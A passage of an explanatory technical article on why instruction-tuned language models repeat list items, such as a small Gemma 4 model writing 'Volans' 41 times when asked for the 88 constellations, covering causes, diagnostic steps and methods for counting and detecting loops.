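# Repeated items in the answers of instruction-tuned language models: how to recognise, score and reduce them

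## What repeated items look like in a model's answer

Instruction-tuned language models, the kind behind chat assistants, sometimes repeat an item many times when the user asks for a list of different ones. The copies may be identical or differ slightly in wording, and the rest of the list often looks normal.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, gave Gemma 4 E2B this request: "List all 88 modern IAU constellations alphabetically. Just the Latin names." Gemma 4 E2B is the smallest model in a family whose parameters anyone can download, with 2.3 billion effective parameters according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The International Astronomical Union (IAU) keeps the official list of constellations, so there is only one correct set of names. The first 47 entries of the model's answer were mostly correct. Entry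 47 was Virgo and entry 48 was Volans, a small southern constellation. The model then repeated Volans for every remaining entry, so the name took up 41 of the 88 lines.

The alphabetical order shows that the model skipped names before the first repeat, in the part of the list that looks correct. In a correct list, Virgo is number 86, followed only by Volans and Vulpecula. The model reached Virgo at number 47, so it had already skipped at least 39 names and had 41 numbers left to fill with only two names remaining in alphabetical order.

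Other models repeat items too. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested two small open models on prompts for structured output such as tables, logs and lists. Under the developers' recommended settings, 28% of the items from Qwen3-4B and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B were duplicates. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that looping became less severe as training data improved and models grew, then became severe again in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), repetition is now most visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own machines, and in models compressed to save memory.

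### How a model writes a list

A language model works in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 of them. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, in view of all the text so far. RLHF Book's *Definitions* writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities:

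P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next step. The model's output therefore becomes part of its input. When Gemma wrote entry 49, its input already contained "48. Volans".

The decoding method is the rule for picking the token, and it is chosen separately from the model. Suppose that after "48." the model gives Volans a probability of 0.6, Vulpecula 0.3 and Vela 0.1 (the numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity).

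- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token, here Volans. The same prompt then gives the same answer every time.
- **Temperature** changes how peaked the probabilities are before a random draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 Volans rises to 0.78, and at τ = 2 it falls to 0.47.
- **Top-p sampling** cuts off the unlikely tail. It goes down the tokens from the most probable and keeps them until their total reaches a threshold p. With p = 0.8 it keeps Volans and Vulpecula, drops Vela, and draws between the two that remain at odds of two to one.

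Greedy decoding is known for producing loops. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a model from the Pythia research family the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue them greedily. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases. Random sampling can also produce loops, as in the constellation answer, which came from a run at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95.

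A model ends its answer by emitting an end-of-sequence token. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models instead emit a marker that closes the model's turn. Either ending is called a natural stop. If the model emits neither, the software cuts the text off at a length limit, which was 1,536 new tokens in the constellation run.

### Where training and grading come in

Pretraining only teaches a model to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, answers George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and his dates in office and stops.

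Part of that further training is instruction tuning, in which the model learns the form of an answer, token by token, from examples of requests with good answers. Preference training works on whole answers instead. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. Since people can't compare every answer, developers often train a reward model on the comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score in place of human judgement.

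An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare it with another. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT 3.5 as a judge to check facts in machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Human raters, reward models and LLM judges can all overlook repeats. When their verdicts are used in training, an overlooked repeat counts as part of a good answer.

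### Tight loops, soft loops and near-duplicates

In a **tight loop** the model emits the same short sequence of tokens over and over, usually until it reaches the length limit. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the largest Gemma 4 model for every episode of the television series *The Wire*, and it could get stuck on "S1E6: The Detail ... no." and write that phrase again and again. Mahaut and Franzon have an exact definition for a loop like this. From some position T onward, every token equals the token n places later:

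w_t = w_{t+n} for all t ≥ T

Here n is the length of the cycle. A reader who scrolls down sees the same text over and over. Software can also detect the cycle easily, because an exact match is enough to find it, and the generation usually ends at the length limit, which the serving program records.

A **soft loop** keeps the layout of a list going while entry after entry gives the same answer. The 41 lines of Volans are an example. They don't meet the definition above because the line number changes each time, so the token sequence never repeats exactly. This matters in practice because a detector that looks for repeated spans of text can miss collapsed lists. Lazaridis and colleagues tried one on 81 outputs that human reviewers had also labelled, and it missed 12 such lists.

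The length limit doesn't help detect soft loops either, because a list that counts to 88 has a natural place to end. In one test of Gemma 4 E4B, the next model up in size, 9 of 48 answers contained loops, but 47 of the 48 ended naturally, including at least eight of the looping ones.

**Near-duplicates** are items that repeat an earlier item in different words. In a list of tips for better sleep, the third might be "Avoid caffeine in the evening" and the ninth "Skip coffee late in the day". Each is sensible alone, so to notice the repetition the reader has to remember the third tip while reading the ninth, which gets harder as the list grows. Ivgi and colleagues separate this from verbatim repetition and put it under the broader heading of "degenerate text". They found it awkward to measure because it takes so many forms.

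Recognising repeated items requires knowing what the names refer to, because comparing spellings can miss repeats and merge separate items. Piscis Volans is an older name for the constellation Volans, so a list with both names repeats an item, but a checker that counts only exact matches as repeats would miss it. Hydra and Hydrus are separate constellations, but a checker that merges similar strings would delete one of them.

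Real outputs don't always fit one form. An edited version of E2B produced a run of lines that all began "Volans Australis Septentrionalis Meridionalis" and then repeated "Minor" many times, with some lines ending in "Major". None of the lines named a real constellation. Their numbers and endings varied, so there was no exact cycle and the entries did not all match.

A model can also get stuck in a self-correction loop, where it keeps revising one uncertain point without settling it. It may go on for thousands of tokens, rewording its doubts each time. This occurs mostly in the reasoning that some models write before the answer, so the user may get a late answer or none, rather than a list with repeated items.

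### Repetition that is not a fault

Plenty of good text contains repetition. A song has a refrain, and a program may call the same function in several places. A closing summary restates points on purpose, so nobody should count them as new items. Sometimes the user asks for the same line many times. Chen and Wang tested such requests and found that samplers designed to stop loops reduced the share that models completed from above 90% to about 10%.

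Lists can also contain legitimate repeats. In one prompt, Lazaridis and colleagues ask for all U.S. presidents, numbered 1 to 47. A correct answer has Grover Cleveland at 22 and 24 and Donald Trump at 45 and 47. In another, they ask for the EU member states with the year each one joined. Ten joined in 2004, so a correct answer repeats that year for ten different countries.

Repeated items can be correct. When the largest Gemma 4 model was listing the constellations, it checked the end of the alphabet in its notes before answering and correctly wrote "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. The researchers' loop detector flagged the output because several entries in a row matched, although the model went on to give a complete list of 88 lines and stopped by itself.

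An entry counts as a repeat when the user wanted different items and the entry doesn't add one. Grover Cleveland served two non-consecutive terms, so listing him twice is correct in a list of US presidencies but a duplicate in a list of people who have been president.

Some requests ask for more items than exist, which makes repeats harder to judge. Ivgi and colleagues wrote such prompts deliberately. One introduces a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. A model that fills all 25 lines has to repeat itself or invent something. Its repeats are still failures, since it could have stopped after five, but an evaluator should know that the prompt encouraged them.

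Repetition within one answer is also a different fault from sameness across separate answers. If ten people ask a model for a metaphor about time and all ten get a river, each answer may be fine on its own. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of this second fault, covers more than 70 language models and 100 open-ended prompts. It reports that one model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly and that different models' answers resemble one another. The strength of the effect is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the study's central results. They attribute much of the measured similarity to the answers all responding to the same prompt, and they found that changing the prompt reliably raises diversity. They leave open whether the phenomenon is real.

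Repetition within an answer and repetition across answers can occur separately. When Lazaridis and colleagues disabled three neurons in E2B, four constellation runs still collapsed into repetition, with different runs repeating different names. The two faults also need different remedies. A penalty on tokens already in the text can act on the second "Volans" in a list, but not on a river metaphor whose earlier use was in another user's chat.

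### The evaluator's problem

The constellation answer passes most of the quick checks a busy grader would make. It has the 88 entries the user asked for, numbered in order, and gives only Latin names, as instructed. The entries at the top of the list are real constellations in roughly the right order. Volans is also a real constellation, so its first appearance in the list is correct.

Software can force a model to produce well-formed records, but, as Chen and Wang point out, this does not stop the model from repeating a valid one. A table with 41 rows for Volans can still pass an automatic format check.

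The answer omits about half of the constellations. If the first 47 entries are all correct and distinct, the list covers 48 of the 88 names, and the true figure is probably a little lower. The scores depend on how the grader treats the 40 surplus lines. The grader may not notice them, because the list ends at number 88 and so looks complete.

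## Finding out why a model repeats itself

An investigator can rarely tell from a repeated item alone why the model produced it. Gemma 4 E2B may have written Volans 41 times because it could recall no other names, because it lost track of the names already in the list, because of something in its training, or because each repeat made the next one more likely. These explanations predict different effects from changing the prompt, the length of the list or the decoding method, so the investigator can test them one at a time.

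### Running out of answers

The simplest possible cause is that the user asked for more items than the model can recall. Ivgi and colleagues tested this with 95 questions like the one about the Olympic rings, all on facts that appear very often on the web. They worded each prompt to introduce a list of 25 answers, although no question has more than 15. They used greedy decoding and marked each entry as correct, repeated or invented (wrong, but new to the list).

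The experiments covered the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 model families. Pythia is the best for comparing sizes, because all its models had the same training data and procedure. The smaller Pythia models recalled few facts and filled the list by repeating them. Larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. More pretraining had the same effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated facts when it had seen only 2 to 4 billion tokens, and later checkpoints replaced many of the repeats with correct or invented answers. Instruction tuning also led to fewer repeats and more invented answers on average.

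Another set of questions asked about people who don't exist, so the questions had no correct answers. The share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repeats fell. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. A team that sees fewer repeats after moving to a larger model should therefore check whether the new entries are true.

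Within a single answer the order was reversed. The models almost always gave correct answers first, then invented some, and then began to repeat. This held for every pair of model and dataset, far more strongly than it would if the order were random (p < 10⁻⁸). The entries just before the first repeat are therefore the most important for a grader to check.

The same trends appeared when the researchers removed "25" from the prompts, so stating a number was not the whole cause of the repetition. Raising the temperature for Pythia-12B, which makes its output more random, broke some loops, but the lists then contained more invented items and fewer correct answers.

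All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 Lazaridis and colleagues tested the four Gemma 4 models on eight list prompts, using eight random seeds for each prompt with the models' reasoning mode ("thinking") off and on, for a total of 128 answers per model. The table gives the number of answers with loops out of eight, first with thinking off and then on.

| Prompt | E2B | E4B | 26B | 31B |
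|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 constellations | 7 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| Episodes of *Firefly* | 0 / 1 | 7 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Episodes of *The Wire* | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Each of the other five prompts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The other five prompts asked for the original Pokémon, U.S. presidents, Marvel films, EU member states and noble gases.

List length does not explain this pattern. *Firefly* has only 14 episodes, yet E4B with thinking off looped in seven of eight answers. No model looped on the 151 Pokémon. In a later round with new seeds, reworded versions of four of the prompts produced loops in 46 of 256 answers from the unedited models. Requests for all U.S. states and all 118 chemical elements produced none in 128 answers.

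A lack of knowledge fits the results better. On *Firefly*, the models often invented titles or kept repeating "The Message". Raising the length limit to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens did not supply the missing facts. With thinking on, the 26B model failed to finish 34 of 48 answers to the three difficult prompts. Half of these were tight loops, and in the other half the model was still correcting itself when it reached the limit. The researchers regard this as consistent with gaps in what the models can recall, but they did not measure that knowledge separately or establish the cause.

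The five loops counted for the 31B model on the constellations may include false alarms. In the longer runs, the detector wrongly flagged eight complete constellation lists because of their "(none)" entries.

The constellation prompt also shows that a model can run out of answers the prompt allows while it could still give other correct ones. E2B had skipped dozens of names by the time it reached Virgo, and alphabetical order ruled out going back for them. It may well have been able to list some of them. An investigator can check this by asking for the same list in any order, or by asking separately for constellations that begin with C. If the missing names appear, the required order caused the shortage.

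### Losing track of what is already listed

A model may also repeat an item even though it knows plenty of others, because it fails to check the new item against all the earlier ones. Sileo (2025) tested this in *Attention Overflow* by putting a shuffled list with one item missing in the prompt and asking the model to name the missing item. For the numbers 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 4, the answer is 2. Any answer already in the list counted as a repetition.

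The lists ranged from 16 to 1,024 items, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2024. Most of them found missing numbers fairly reliably in lists of fewer than 128 items. Past 256 items, accuracy fell and repetition rose sharply in every model. Sileo says the problem starts at around 100 items. When the prompt listed films a person had watched, the models also recommended films already on the list increasingly often as it grew.

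The models were better at checking an item than at producing a new one. When Sileo named a number and asked Llama 3 8B whether it was in the list, the model answered correctly at least about 75% of the time for lists of under 1,024 items, where guessing gives 50%. In the original task, the model must produce a candidate and compare it with the whole list at once. Sileo suggests that this comparison overloads the attention mechanism, the part of the model that draws information from earlier tokens. In a small model, attention focused on the matching entry when the item was in the list and spread across the whole list when it wasn't. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that overload causes the repeats.

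Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on lists of fewer than 256 numbers improved its performance on similar lists, but not on longer lists or lists of other kinds of items.

The figure of 100 items comes from models more than two years old and from lists that the user supplied in random order, so it isn't a general limit on the lists a model can write. A model that lists the chemical elements by atomic number can work out the next one from the last, so it hardly needs to search the earlier entries. A request for 200 films released in 2022 gives the model no such order to follow, and Sileo saw many repeats when he gave that request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

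Repeats of this kind should look different from the run of Volans. They tend to appear far from the first copy, with good new items in between, and to become more frequent as the list grows. If the model can identify its own duplicates when asked about them one at a time, a failure to keep track is a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge.

### Repetition in the training data

If a model repeats itself even on short lists of familiar things, the next place to look is its training. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested whether models pick up repetition from the text they learn from. They measured it with a score called rep-2, which is the share of two-word sequences in a text that have already occurred in it:

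rep-2 = 1 − (number of different two-word sequences) / (number of all two-word sequences)

Researchers sorted the text in each of five collections by a repetition score, then split each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the text they were trained on.

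This correlation could have another cause, since repetitive documents may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers therefore also trained models on complete collections while randomly hiding repeated sequences from the model's attention, a method they call repetition dropout. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, this lowered the rep-2 score of the model's greedy output from 47% to 10%, while hiding the same number of random words lowered it only to 38%. This is good evidence that learning from repeated words contributes to loops. However, repetition dropout also made the model worse at predicting real text.

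Models copy earlier words because copying often helps them predict text. Names and technical terms recur in ordinary writing, and a model predicts them better if it can draw on their earlier uses. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier uses of words tied to a text's topic, the model gave the later ones noticeably lower probabilities. Hiding earlier uses of grammatical words made little difference.

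Fine-tuning data also affects how much a model repeats itself. Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 score of 48% before fine-tuning. Instruction tuning on Alpaca, a set of short instructions and answers, lowered the score to 15%. Tuning instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which was about twice as repetitive as Alpaca, raised it to 54%. Mixing the two sets gave 42%. The sets also differ in style and subject, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole gap, but the results show that instruction tuning alone doesn't stop a model from repeating itself.

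Some researchers look for the cause in the trained network rather than its data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. He gave each model two random tokens, added its most probable next token, and repeated this step with only the last two tokens as input. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended with one token repeating forever. The figure was only 5% in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same corpus, so corpus and size don't fully explain the repetition. But the test uses tiny fragments with no prompt, and Vera Zúñiga says that a comparison of finished models can't refute Li and colleagues' training experiments.

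### End tokens and narrow fine-tuning

A model can give a complete answer and then fail to stop. It may then start the list again or repeat earlier items under new numbers. The failure to stop can happen when developers cut training examples off before the end token, or leave that token out of the training loss. It can also happen when the serving software is set to stop at a different end marker from the one the model emits.

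Ivgi and colleagues found that training affects when a model stops writing. Pretrained models were generally unable to write anything shorter than the sequences in their training data. Instruction-tuned models produced an end token more readily, which left less room for repeats, but some of them ran on in the wrong format more often than before tuning.

The most useful evidence is where the repeats begin. If the model gives every required item correctly and only then starts repeating, a problem with the end token is the first cause to check. If the list starts repeating halfway through but still ends with a natural stop, as E2B's constellation lists typically did, that suggests a different cause. Reaching the length limit is weak evidence of an end-token problem by itself, since a tight loop also prevents the model from stopping.

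Narrow fine-tuning can leave a model with too few examples of some kinds of output. For example, *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read single bytes instead of tokens and trained it largely on text the model had generated itself. In one version, 46% of the model's answers contained a repeated run of eight words or tokens, compared with 6% and 13% for two other models on the same prompts. Repetition was worse in its Chinese reasoning, for which there was less training data. Fine-tuning on 200 clean long examples reduced the repetition rate on one long Chinese task from 20% to 0%.

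The unconverted model also repeated itself on that task, in two of ten runs. Without that comparison, the developers could have blamed the conversion for the whole problem.

### Loops in reasoning models

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* investigates why loops have returned in reasoning models by testing several open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It counts a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. Among Qwen models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

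When a small model has learned from a larger model's answers, the most useful comparison is between the two. With greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher QwQ-32B in 4%. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers attribute much of the problem to errors in learning. The student also looped more often on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

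They describe two ways in which such errors lead to loops. The first starts with a choice between an easy step, such as restating a fact, and a hard step that makes progress. Suppose the training text takes the easy step with probability p. If the model can't tell which of n hard steps is the right one, the best it can do in training is to spread the remaining probability evenly:

P(easy step) = p, P(each hard step) = (1 − p) / n

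Applied to a list, the formula shows how a model can repeat an item even when it gives most of the probability to writing a new one. Suppose it gives 30% to repeating the last item and divides the other 70% equally among ten new candidates because it can't distinguish the correct one. Each candidate gets 7%, so greedy decoding picks the repeat every time. Random sampling would produce a new item 70% of the time, but nine in ten of those would be wrong. This may help to explain why Ivgi and colleagues found more inventions at higher temperatures.

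The researchers deliberately produced this kind of loop in a small model by training it on walks through a simple graph, where only one of five branches at a junction led to the goal. The training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start the other 30%. The model did not learn to recognise the correct branch, so under greedy decoding it kept going back. It reached the goal about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. The loops disappeared on a graph with shorter branches, where the correct choice was easier to learn.

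The second kind of error is much smaller. In another version of the task, the training walks were equally likely to take any of the five branches on every visit to the junction. The model learned nearly equal probabilities, but the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept selecting the same few branches. Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% with some randomness.

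The two cases respond differently to temperature, so changing it can help tell them apart. If raising the temperature a little removes the loops and the answers are as short as they should be, the learning errors are probably small. In the harder task, a version of the model trained on walks that also explored wrong branches had mostly stopped looping at temperature 1, but it still took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner.

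Another test is to have a stronger model continue the unfinished text. When OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairs of letters, researchers gave its teacher model the text up to the start of the final loop. The teacher continued without looping, also under greedy decoding, so the text alone was not enough to cause the loop.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. The problems cover seven kinds of task, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which a group of digits repeats, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Numerical loops occurred in pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. They affected 45% of responses from one 7-billion-parameter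 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but under 3% from each instruction-tuned model tested.

Statement loops often followed many closely spaced sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait". The model had got stuck and was rewording the same attempt before it started to repeat itself exactly. Numerical loops tended to follow long calculations that filled the context with digits. In both cases, the text before the first exact repeat is a better clue to the cause than the loop itself.

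#### Do larger models loop less?

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* reports less looping in larger models of the same family, but Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and either a model's size or whether it learned from a teacher.

Part of the disagreement may come from which kinds of loops the studies count. In Duan and colleagues' results for Qwen3, statement loops fall from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 4% at 32 billion, but numerical loops rise from 19% to 26%, so the total stays at around 30%. The contest problems in the other study may mostly provoke statement loops. Duan and colleagues also compared models from many families, where differences in training can hide an effect of size.

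Li and colleagues found that in OPT, an older family of pretrained models, repetition dropped sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but fell little after that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Size seems to help with some loops, but it would be unwise to rely on a larger model without testing it on the intended task.

### How one repeat leads to the next

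None of this explains why E2B wrote Volans 41 times rather than twice. The reason may be self-reinforcement, in which each repeat makes another more likely. To measure this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the text to a model with 750 million parameters, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

For the nth copy of a sentence with L tokens, their main measure is the average probability of its tokens:

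TP(n) = (1/L) × [P(first token) + … + P(last token)]

where each probability takes into account all the text before that token. They also counted how many tokens had become more probable than in the first copy, and how many of those were now the most probable choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

They did this for 3,000 sentences: 1,000 from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable. All three measures rose with further copies, then levelled off. The effect also appeared in the random strings, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which includes most of what a model writes under greedy decoding.

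Speech models show a similar effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment on models that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more times they had inserted the word, the more often the model said it.

Xu and colleagues explain self-reinforcement as a shortcut. When the model has seen "I love oranges" and reaches "I love" again, it can copy the word that came next last time. Lazaridis and colleagues describe earlier work that identified "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that act as copying circuits, and "repetition neurons", whose activity researchers can change to make repeated tokens more or less likely.

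Li and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. The two accounts are compatible, since training could build the copying circuits that then keep a loop going. The graph experiments support this. When one in a thousand training walks only looped, the model behaved normally at first. Once it began to loop, however, the probability that it would continue rose towards 1.

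It is less certain how far this applies to soft loops, because Xu and colleagues repeated whole sentences exactly, while the entries in a collapsed list have different numbers. "48. Volans" probably makes "49. Volans" more likely in much the same way, but their experiment didn't test this. *LoopGuard* (2026), a study of how to interrupt loops during generation, also notes that researchers understand how to provoke loops better than they understand why loops persist.

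### Evidence for more than one mechanism

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether all loops come from copying by getting a model to produce the same repeated text in two ways. In the first, the model continued an ordinary piece of human writing and fell into a loop by itself. In the second, the prompt already contained the looping phrase twice, to encourage copying. Because the output was identical, any difference had to lie in how the model produced it.

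When Pythia-1.4B looped after ordinary text, it gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start. Many attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, contributed to the loop. After the copied phrase, the model's confidence was low at first and then rose quickly. Only a few heads contributed to this loop, and some worked against it.

Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. In one example, the greedy output repeated the line "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". With the copied phrase in the prompt, top-p sampling still gave that line at every setting shown. With the natural prompt, a low top-p setting produced a loop about a different film, and higher settings produced no loop.

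Two attention heads were active in both cases, but after ordinary text they reached full strength only once the output contained a couple of repeats. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one process may start a loop and copying may then take over. If so, a fix that weakens copying could shorten loops without removing whatever started them. The study covered only Pythia models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the differences were less pronounced in the smallest one. Gemma 4 may not have the same heads or the same division of labour.

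### A short diagnostic sequence

The cheapest checks come first in practice, even where they concern the less common causes.

1. **Check the template and the end token.** Print the exact text that reaches the model, including special markers, and compare it with the format in the developer's documentation. Make sure the serving software stops on the marker that the model actually emits. Then note for each faulty answer where the first repeat occurs and whether the answer ended with a natural stop.

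2. **Compare greedy decoding with moderate sampling.** Keep the prompt fixed and use the developer's recommended settings for the sampled runs. If the repeats turn into correct new items, greedy decoding was a large part of the problem. If they turn into inventions, the model probably lacks the answers. If nothing changes, the loop may already be too strong for ordinary sampling to break, a state called a lock.

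A few runs are not enough to rule out looping. A model that loops with probability r produces n clean runs in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At a loop rate of 20%, three clean runs in a row happen about half the time, and ten about one time in nine. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loop. *One Byte, One Token* reports that the original model looped in two of ten runs on a task, but in none when it was sampled only three times.

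3. **Try several prompts.** Include a list of similar length that the model should know well, such as the U.S. states or the chemical elements. Ask for the failing list in a different order, ask for half as many items, and ask for a few of the missing items by themselves. Also switch the reasoning mode on or off if the model has one. In the Gemma 4 tests, the 31B model went from one loop in 64 answers to 13 when thinking was on.

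4. **Inspect the training data.** Run the same prompts on the model as it was before the latest fine-tuning. If it repeats itself just as often, the new data is probably not to blame. If it doesn't, search the new examples for repeated phrases and duplicate list items, check that every example ends with the correct marker, and see whether there are enough long answers in the language and format that fail.

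## Detecting and counting repeats

An evaluator can measure repetition by counting the entries in a list that repeat an earlier one, or by checking whether the answer contains a loop. Counting takes more work, but it also finds repeats that are reworded or scattered through the list. Loop detection gives only a yes or no for each answer, but simple software can run it on thousands of answers.

### Counting repeated entries

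Suppose a user asks for eight tips for better sleep and the model gives this list:

> 1. Avoid caffeine in the evening
> 2. Keep the bedroom dark
> 3. Go to bed at the same time every night
> 4. keep the bedroom dark.
> 5. Skip coffee late in the day
> 6. Keep the bedroom cool
> 7. **Keep the bedroom dark**
> 8. Get some daylight in the morning

The count takes five steps.

1. Split the answer into items. Use only the final answer, because a draft in the model's reasoning would make every item look like a repeat. One line is usually one item, but tables and comma-separated lists need their own rules. Chen and Wang wrote a separate extraction pattern for each prompt.
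2. Strip the list markers, such as numbers and bullets. Remove only one marker per line, or "12. 1984" will lose the title of the novel as well as its number.
3. Normalise the text. Change it to lower case, reduce runs of spaces to one, and remove formatting and final punctuation. Discard any entry that is now empty.
4. Find exact repeats. Keep the first copy and count each later one. Tips 4 and 7 are now identical to tip 2.
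5. Group near-duplicates by meaning. Go through the remaining entries in order and ask whether each one adds anything to those before it. Tip 5 repeats tip 1. Tip 6 looks like tip 2 but gives different advice.

The list has eight entries but only five different tips:

share of repeats = 1 − (different items) / (all items) = 1 − 5/8 = 37.5%

By the same formula, the 40 surplus lines of Volans give the constellation list a share of 45%.

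Some runs never produce an answer, so the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Chen and Wang give a run zero items if it reaches the length limit before the answer begins. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B finished its reasoning in 62% of runs on structured prompts. It produced an average of 34% of the requested items with unfinished runs counted as zero, which works out to about 55% for finished runs alone. It is best to report both figures.

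Counts should come from the stored output, not from what appears on screen. *One Byte, One Token* traces some apparent stuttering in its byte-level Qwen model to the serving software, which sent text twice while streaming. The same requests gave clean text without streaming.

### Grouping items that differ in wording

For a closed list such as the constellations, the evaluator can match entries against a key of correct names. The key can include known variants, so Piscis Volans counts as Volans. Lazaridis and colleagues used a 50-item key to check 128 lists of U.S. states from their original and edited models, and found that 127 contained every state.

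Open lists have no answer key, so the evaluator has to compare the entries with each other. A simple method divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both. "Keep the bedroom dark" and "Keep the bedroom cool" share three of five words, so they score 0.6. "Avoid caffeine in the evening" and "Skip coffee late in the day" share only "in" and "the" out of nine words, so they score 0.22. The caffeine tips mean the same thing but score lower, so any threshold that merges them also merges the bedroom tips, which give different advice.

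Embedding models handle synonyms better. They turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. However, a high score shows only that the texts are related. "Nap after lunch" and "Don't nap after lunch" may score highly although they give opposite advice. Entries in the same list can also score higher because they answer the same request.

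An evaluator who picks a similarity threshold such as 0.85 without human labels cannot know how many of the merged entries are real duplicates. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches, because a list of n entries contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 entries and 3,828 for 88. If the threshold wrongly matches 1% of pairs, it produces about two false matches in the shorter list and 38 in the longer one. Borrowing a threshold from another project doesn't solve this, because similarity scores differ between embedding models and topics.

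A better way to set the threshold is to have two people label a few hundred pairs of items as repeats or not, without seeing the scores. The pairs should come from the kind of list being tested, and many should have scores close to the likely threshold, because most randomly chosen pairs are easy to label. The evaluator can then choose a threshold using half of the labelled pairs and measure its errors on the other half.

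Matching pairs must then be grouped, which can go wrong even when each match is reasonable. For example, software that joins every matching pair could put "Avoid caffeine in the evening", "Avoid caffeine and alcohol in the evening" and "Avoid alcohol in the evening" in one group, although the first and last are different advice. Comparing each tip with all the earlier ones avoids this. The second tip counts as new because it adds alcohol, and the third is a repeat because it adds nothing further. A person or an LLM judge can make these decisions, and similarity scores can help select the pairs worth checking.

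### Four published rules for detecting loops

Studies of loops usually look for exact copies. Four of them use quite different thresholds.

Lazaridis and colleagues count an answer as having a tight loop if it ends with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row. They count it as having a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical after the software strips list markers, lowercases the text and normalises the spacing.

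Chen and Wang count a loop when a span of at least 4 tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row and the copies cover at least 60 tokens in total. Their detector checks spans of up to 400 tokens.

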